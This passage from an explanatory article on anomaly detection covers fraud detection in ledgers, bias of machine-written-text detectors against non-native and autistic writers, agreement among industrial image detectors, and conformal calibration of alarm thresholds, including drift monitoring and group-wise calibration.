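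The researchers also used a public artificial ledger with 102,429 entries and eight types of anomaly. The nearest-neighbour detector had the most hits in the first 1,000 entries, but its first "cross-linked clearing", in which a payment settles an unrelated transaction, ranked 4,641st. Two simpler detectors, which check only how unusual each field's value is, had far fewer hits but found all eight types within the first 1,386 entries. Even a classifier trained on the labels found no cross-linked clearing in its first 1,000. All of these methods score one line at a time, but the evidence of a cross-linked clearing is a mismatch between two entries. When the researchers compared each payment with the transaction it settled, all 20 cases ranked in the first 1,000.

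Expert feedback, which worked so well on the handwritten zeros described earlier, did little to increase the number of anomaly types found. When a simulated accountant reviewed 100 entries and a detector retrained on the answers after every 25, the average number of anomalies found rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of types rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The accountant can label only the entries the detector ranks highly enough for review, so the detector mostly learns to find more anomalies of the types it already finds.

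Results by type cover only labelled types of anomaly. The company ledgers may contain real fraud, but the study counts every unaltered posting as normal, so if a detector ranked a real fraud first, the study would count that as a false alarm. The results also leave out any type of fraud that nobody thought to imitate.

### Text that is too predictable

Detectors of machine-written text often reverse the usual rule and flag text for low surprisal. Language models tend to choose probable words, so predictable text looks machine-written. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. An average of 2.5 nats gives a perplexity of about 12, and an average of 3 gives about 20. These detectors can wrongly flag the work of a person who writes in common words and stock phrases.

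*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as machine-written. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

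*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, also reports that detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, even though a machine had chosen the new words. Simplifying the American essays made detectors flag more of them. These results are better evidence about the role of word choice than the group comparison, because the writers in the two groups also differed in age and assignment.

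Detectors have changed since 2023. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the same English essays and on Czech essays. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. The table shows the share of presumably human texts that the detectors flagged.

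| Test | Detector | Group of concern | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Average of seven | TOEFL essays: 61.3% | American pupils: 5.1% |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | Same TOEFL essays: 23.1% | Same American essays: 0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | Non-native writers of Czech: 2.0% | Native Czech pupils: 1.0% |
| Chambers and Kelley | OpenAI, 2019 | Autism forums: 1.9% | General forums: 1.5% |

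The gap on the English essays is smaller than in 2023 but still large. Low surprisal doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with surprisal under another language model. In Czech, non-native writers' texts had higher average surprisal than native pupils' texts (3.48 against 3.19 nats). Al Ali and colleagues suggest that a limited vocabulary lowers surprisal while grammatical mistakes raise it, and that there are more chances to make mistakes in Czech. They found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of their Czech tests.

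One of their own detectors shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. At first, it wrongly flagged 47.6% of the non-native essays as AI-written and only 28.4% of the native ones. But the files of native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, and the detector treated them as a sign of human writing. With ordinary spaces in their place, it flagged 57.6% of the native essays, a higher share than of the non-native ones.

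The difference in flag rates between the Reddit forums is small, and posting in an autism forum is an uncertain sign of being autistic. Low surprisal doesn't explain the difference. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, which should have led to fewer flags, and the difference remained after Chambers and Kelley adjusted for perplexity and length.

Some commercial detectors now produce very few false positives overall. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on application essays from before ChatGPT. The rates were much higher when verdicts of "mixed" authorship counted as flags.

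A low overall false positive rate can hide a badly affected group. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of a group that makes up 2% of writers, and 0.1% of everyone else, its overall rate is only 0.5%. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Stowe and colleagues (2026) found that essays by learners of English were labelled machine-written more often across sixteen systems. So the bias that Liang and colleagues described hasn't disappeared, but its size depends heavily on the detector and the language.

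### Editing the same text

Comparing two versions of the same document removes many differences between groups of writers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tests 13 public detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English, each before and after professional editing. Most of the documents are academic manuscripts and application essays. The editing company forbids its editors to let AI rewrite text.

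Editing documents from before ChatGPT to improve their language raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Across the 13 detectors, the share of unedited texts wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation may come from the threshold, because Park and colleagues rescaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector.

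*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that native speakers with a fluent, formal style are most at risk of being falsely flagged. One open detector flagged 56% of their essays at a threshold meant to produce 1% false alarms. Correcting the grammar of non-native essays raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase for fluent native writing given the same treatment. This is compatible with the TOEFL experiment, in which improving the essays lowered the number of flags, because correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable, while richer vocabulary makes it less so.

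The proposed explanation uses the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson argument. A detector that uses only a text's probability under a language model has a proxy for p(text | machine) but none for p(text | human), so it flags predictable text even when people are just as likely to write it. Smirnov measured how often different scores rank a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 0.5 means no preference. Three scores based on absolute predictability got between 0.675 and 0.907. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two detectors that correct for what is expected in the context, got 0.328 and 0.454.

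Detectors trained on labelled examples showed the same tendency, and much of it seems to come from earlier training. Smirnov fitted a simple classifier to the activations of a language network that had never been trained to detect machine-written text. On text from unfamiliar language models, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fully trained detector. So about three-quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing was already available from the network's general training, which an auditor of the labelled texts wouldn't see.

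Smirnov tried many ways to remove the bias, but those that worked either made the detector worse at recognising text from unfamiliar language models or moved the false alarms to other writers. The only exception was training on labelled examples of formal human writing, which commercial developers may already do. The evidence that predictability drives the scores depends on how predictability is measured. Smirnov measured it inside the detector's own network and found that the usual outside measure, surprisal under another language model, was a poor substitute. That could explain why Al Ali and colleagues found so little correlation with surprisal, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether predictability drives the scores.

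### When detectors agree

All of these comparisons depend on correct labels, and a reference set may contain anomalies labelled as normal. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) trained 19 detectors on photographs of shiny metal parts. All 19 performed worse than on standard benchmarks, which made the researchers suspect the training photographs. They then used agreement among the detectors to look for anomalies mislabelled as normal.

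Each detector scored the supposedly normal pictures it had trained on. Any picture that at least six detectors flagged became a candidate for expert review. The researchers also tested removing all the candidates from the training set and retraining the detectors. The table shows some of the results for three sets of photographs with different colouring, using the average of the F1 scores for normal and defective pictures before and after removal.

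| Detector | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.861 → 0.956 | 0.712 → 0.735 | 0.744 → 0.849 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 → 0.798 | 0.500 → 0.764 | 0.820 → 0.723 |
| CFlow | 0.863 → 0.852 | 0.170 → 0.531 | 0.721 → 0.309 |
| DRAEM | 0.719 → 0.689 | 0.657 → 0.852 | 0.686 → 0.360 |

Removal helped most in the second set, though its test contained only ten defective pictures. In the third set, it made two of these detectors much worse. That could happen if the candidates included unusual parts without defects, which the detectors needed to learn the full range of normal pictures. Szklarzewski and colleagues recommend that experts review the candidates selectively instead of discarding them all. Removing the same number of pictures at random would have helped show how much of the change came from which pictures were removed.

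The detectors' errors aren't independent, so six flags out of 19 are weaker evidence of an anomaly than they seem. If the errors were independent and each detector wrongly flagged 5% of normal pictures, only about one normal picture in 4,000 would get six or more flags, and the three training sets together had just 905 pictures. But the detectors trained on the same pictures, and many industrial detectors also take their features from networks trained on ImageNet. If those features exaggerate the importance of a harmless reflection, many detectors may flag it.

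This effect was large for the TOEFL essays. If the seven detectors had made their errors independently, all seven would have flagged at most about 3 of the 91 essays as AI-written. Instead, all seven flagged 18 essays that people had written. A school that required all seven to agree before accusing a student would still have falsely accused the writers of those 18 essays.

A detector with different training can help expose a shared bias. Pangram 4, for example, flagged none of the 1,593 control pages that the open detector had flagged, which supported the view that those flags were errors. But adding detectors doesn't help against masking. A defect that appears in many training pictures can get too few votes to reach the experts, so those pictures stay in the reference set.

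## Calibrating the alarm threshold

The same score can mean different things in different detectors, as the 13 text detectors with a shared cut-off showed. Conformal p-values put any detector's scores on a common scale, so a user can choose the false positive rate in advance.

### From a score to a p-value

The method requires a calibration set, which consists of n normal inputs that the detector didn't train on. The detector scores them all. For a new input,

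p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the input if p is no higher than a chosen level α. Suppose a bank scores 999 legitimate payments, and four of them score at least as high as a new payment. Then p is (1 + 4)/1,000, or 0.005. With α at 1%, the bank flags the payment.

If the new payment is legitimate, the chance that p is at or below α is at most α. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a short proof based on ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new payment from the 999 others except that it came last, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it ranks in the top ten is 1%. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution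 or on how good the detector is.

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new normal input together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but last year's payments and today's may not. The scoring function also has to stay fixed after training. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) warns that several detectors in a popular software library don't meet this requirement, so their p-values wouldn't be valid.

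*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal thresholds on language models that scored emails for phishing and spam. The target was to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate emails. With Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that used only 11 different scores, an ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of them and the conformal one flagged 0.8%. The ordinary threshold was based on 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance probably doesn't explain an error rate four times the target. The threshold may have fallen on a score shared by many emails, all of which the ordinary method then flagged. But the conformal threshold also reduced the share of malicious emails caught, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which used ten scores, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4% because no threshold between those scores came closer to the 1% target without exceeding it.

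### Many inputs, one calibration set

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a bank might have collected, but the bank has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use an earlier result to show how much the actual false positive rate varies between sets. With 999 calibration scores, no ties and α at 1%, the rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is 1%, but about one bank in 14 would have a rate above 1.5% for as long as it used the same set.

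Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration scores, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer anomalies.

Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs depend on one another. If the set happens to contain too few high scores, every new p-value tends to be too low. With n calibration inputs, the correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates when a test combines many of them. Fisher's combination test pools the logarithms of many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomalies, and it assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that with three new inputs for every calibration input, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate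 has a rate of 20.5%.

A bank with a limited number of analysts may care more about how many of its flags are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest and finding the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

where q is the target rate. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Suppose there are ten payments, q is 10%, and the lowest p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.039, with the rest above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is above its limit, but the fourth is below its own, so the procedure flags all four payments.

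This procedure remains valid under a particular kind of positive dependence, and Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values from a shared calibration set have it. The false discovery rate is an average, so the share of alarms that are false can be higher in a particular batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share.

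### Anomalies in the calibration set

A bank can't be sure that its 999 "legitimate" payments contain no fraud. Suppose ten are unnoticed frauds with very high scores. A new fraud that scores above the 989 legitimate payments but below those ten gets a p-value of 11/1,000, or 0.011, so it isn't flagged at a 1% threshold. Hidden anomalies usually make a detector miss more real anomalies and raise fewer false alarms than intended.

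*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this using CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal inputs and images from six other collections as the anomalies. The results below are averages over the six collections, with a target of 1% and a calibration set containing 5% anomalies. The last column compares the share of anomalies caught with the share caught without cleaning the set.

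| Treatment of the calibration set | False positive rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove the highest-scoring 5% unchecked | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest-scoring pictures and remove the anomalies | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Check 50 random pictures and keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every anomaly | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Removing the highest-scoring pictures from the calibration set without checking them catches more anomalies, but it also discards normal pictures, and false alarms rise to more than three times the target. Checking the 50 highest-scoring pictures by hand gives most of the benefit of a perfectly clean set. A calibration set of 50 random pictures is useless here because the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

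Contamination can raise the false positive rate if the hidden anomalies score lower than normal inputs, as images of house numbers do under a flow trained on CIFAR-10. But Bashari and colleagues prove a bound that implies the increase is small. With 5% contamination and a target rate of 1%, the false positive rate can't exceed about 1.05%.

### When normal inputs change

Drift after calibration can cause larger errors. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, normal inputs scored 25% higher than during calibration, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of them flagged about 10%.

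If the mix of inputs has changed but each kind of normal input still looks the same, weights can correct the p-value:

p = (w_new + sum of the weights of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (w_new + sum of all calibration weights)

An input's weight is how common its kind is now, divided by how common it was in the calibration set. Suppose a bank calibrated on 900 daytime and 100 night-time payments, but half of its payments now occur at night. Night-time payments get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and daytime payments 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If exactly four calibration payments, all made at night, score higher than a new night-time payment, the new payment's unweighted p-value is 5/1,001, or 0.005. Its weighted p-value is 25/1,005, or 0.025, so the payment no longer counts as unusual at the 1% level.

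Araz and Spannowsky use simulated particle collisions to show how much this can matter. Physicists look for a new particle as an excess of collisions around one mass, and they estimate the background from collisions at neighbouring masses. A classifier's anomaly scores were correlated with mass, so p-values calibrated on the neighbours were too low. Taken at face value, they implied an excess of about 46 standard deviations, when physicists normally claim a discovery at five. No new particle was present, and weighting removed the false excess.

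In practice, the weights have to be estimated, and if the estimate is based on incoming data, a real cluster of anomalies can look like a change in what is normal. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that no weight can help with a kind of input that the calibration set lacks. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) notes that weighting also breaks the dependence property that makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure safe. Controlling the false discovery rate then requires a different procedure.

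To find out whether drift has occurred, a developer can watch the p-values over time. For normal, exchangeable inputs they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A conformal martingale turns this into a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, after each input, by

0.5 / √p

Each p-value multiplies the stake by a factor, which shrinks the stake when p is above 0.25 and grows it when p is below 0.25. The factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 1% chance that a stake starting at 1 ever reaches 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the stake by 125, which is enough to raise an alarm from the starting stake. Either a change in the normal inputs or a wave of fraud could cause the alarm, and the alarm alone can't distinguish them.

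This limit requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, which is hard to ensure when a developer reuses one frozen calibration set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) has no proof for that case and relies on false alarm rates measured on test streams. *WATCH* (2025) builds the bet from weighted p-values, which lets a developer choose which hypothesis to monitor.

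An outside auditor can use the same idea without knowing anything about the detector's training. If the auditor submits new inputs known to be normal and the p-values cluster near zero, the calibration doesn't fit those inputs.

### The ranking stays the same

A higher anomaly score never gets a higher p-value, so calibration can't reverse the ranking of two inputs. A feature that doesn't affect the score can't affect the p-value either. For example, calibrating the CIFAR-10 flow on new photographs would limit false alarms to 1%, but the flow would still accept nearly every image of a house number, because it mostly gives them lower anomaly scores than the photographs. A detector that scored inputs at random would also meet the 1% limit, but it would flag only 1% of anomalies.

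Bates and colleagues applied an isolation forest to several standard datasets with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table shows averages for their unadjusted p-values.

| Dataset | False alarms among flags | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI (images of objects) | 2.5% | 0% |
| Cover (forest types) | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 67.9% |
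| Shuttle (spacecraft sensors) | 19.6% | 98.1% |

The false discovery rate stays below 20% for all five detectors, but the share of anomalies caught ranges from none to nearly all. On ALOI, the detector meets the target mostly by flagging nothing. An auditor who checked only whether a company met its stated false alarm rate would pass all five.

### Separate calibration for each group

The guarantee also doesn't control how false alarms are distributed across groups. Suppose 90% of normal inputs come from group A and 10% from group B, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of A's and 5.5% of B's. Of 10,000 normal inputs, it flags 45 of the 9,000 from A and 55 of the 1,000 from B. The overall rate is 1%, exactly as intended, but the detector flags normal inputs from B eleven times as often as those from A.

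*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found gaps of this kind with a related method, which gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one in 90% of cases. The sets met that target overall, but they contained the right answer for over 99% of adults under 40 and only about 82% of those aged 60 or over, who had the highest risk of disease.

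The standard remedy, called Mondrian calibration, compares each new input only with calibration inputs from the same group. If inputs are exchangeable within each group, the false positive rate is at most α in every group. The developer must define the groups before looking at the scores. A similar guarantee for every individual is impossible without further assumptions, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes.

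Each group needs its own calibration data. With 50 normal inputs from B, the lowest possible p-value is again about 2%, so a detector with α at 1% could never flag anyone in B, even a real fraudster. Flags become possible with 99 inputs, but the false positive rate is still unreliable, and about one in seven calibration sets of that size would give B a rate above 2%. The problem gets worse when a developer wants to protect combinations of attributes. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided people into 12 groups by race and education. Calibrating each group separately raised coverage in the worst-covered group from 86.7% to 92.5%, against a target of 90%, but it also raised coverage in groups that were already above the target and widened the overall gap.

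Equal false positive rates can also mean unequal detection. In an invented example, scores for normal cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 in A and 0.98 in B, scores for anomalies follow one with mean 4 in both groups, and all the standard deviations are 1. A single threshold of 2.58 produces the false positive rates above and catches 92% of anomalies in each group. Separate calibration lowers A's threshold to 2.33 and raises B's to 3.30. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 1%, but the detector catches 95% of the anomalies in A and only 76% in B. This may be a good trade for a bank that blocks cards, but at a hospital looking for tumours it could leave patients in B worse off, and training a detector that handles B better would be preferable.

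Often nobody knows which group an input belongs to. A school that wanted a separate threshold for non-native writers would have to know who they are, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that using such an attribute requires authorised access to it. If people state their own group, a fraudster can claim the group with the more lenient threshold.

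One cautious solution is to compute a p-value for every possible group and use the highest. This protects each group from excess false alarms, because the highest p-value is never below the one for the input's true group. In the invented example, this applies B's threshold of 3.30 to every input. The false positive rate in A falls to 0.05%, but the detector now catches only 76% of the anomalies in A, as it does in B.

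Another option is to use a model's guess about which group an example belongs to. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) calibrates an anomaly score for the spectra of astronomical objects separately for each class that its classifier predicts. The guarantee then applies to predicted classes, so it may not protect a true class that the classifier often gets wrong. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can use probabilities of group membership, but for unobserved attributes its guarantee requires a further condition on the information those probabilities are based on. When nobody has specified any groups, *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) searches a learned representation for groups with poor coverage, so its protection depends on what that representation captures.

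### Comparison with a classical test

Grubbs's test and a conformal p-value both control false alarms, but the first assumes a bell curve and the second assumes exchangeability.

The bell-curve assumption helps a lot when there is little data. Under that assumption, the 15 in the list of ten numbers from the start was an outlier at the 5% level. If the other nine numbers serve as the calibration set, the conformal p-value of the 15 is 1/10, and replacing the 15 with a million wouldn't change it. Ranks don't measure how far away a value is, so the conformal method needs at least 19 calibration values before it can flag anything at 5%.

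With plenty of data, the conformal method is safer than the classical one if the classical assumption may be wrong. Araz and Spannowsky compared it with a standard physics test that checks whether an event count exceeds an assumed background. When the assumed background was 10% too low, the standard test's false alarm rate rose from 5% to about 25%, while the conformal method's stayed at 5%. However, the comparison favours the conformal method because its 20,000 reference counts came from the true background. If they had come from a different background, its false alarm rate could have been wrong too.

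Both methods can miss anomalies while keeping to their false alarm rates. Anyone can predict masking from Grubbs's formula, but researchers discovered the flow's problem with house numbers only by testing it.
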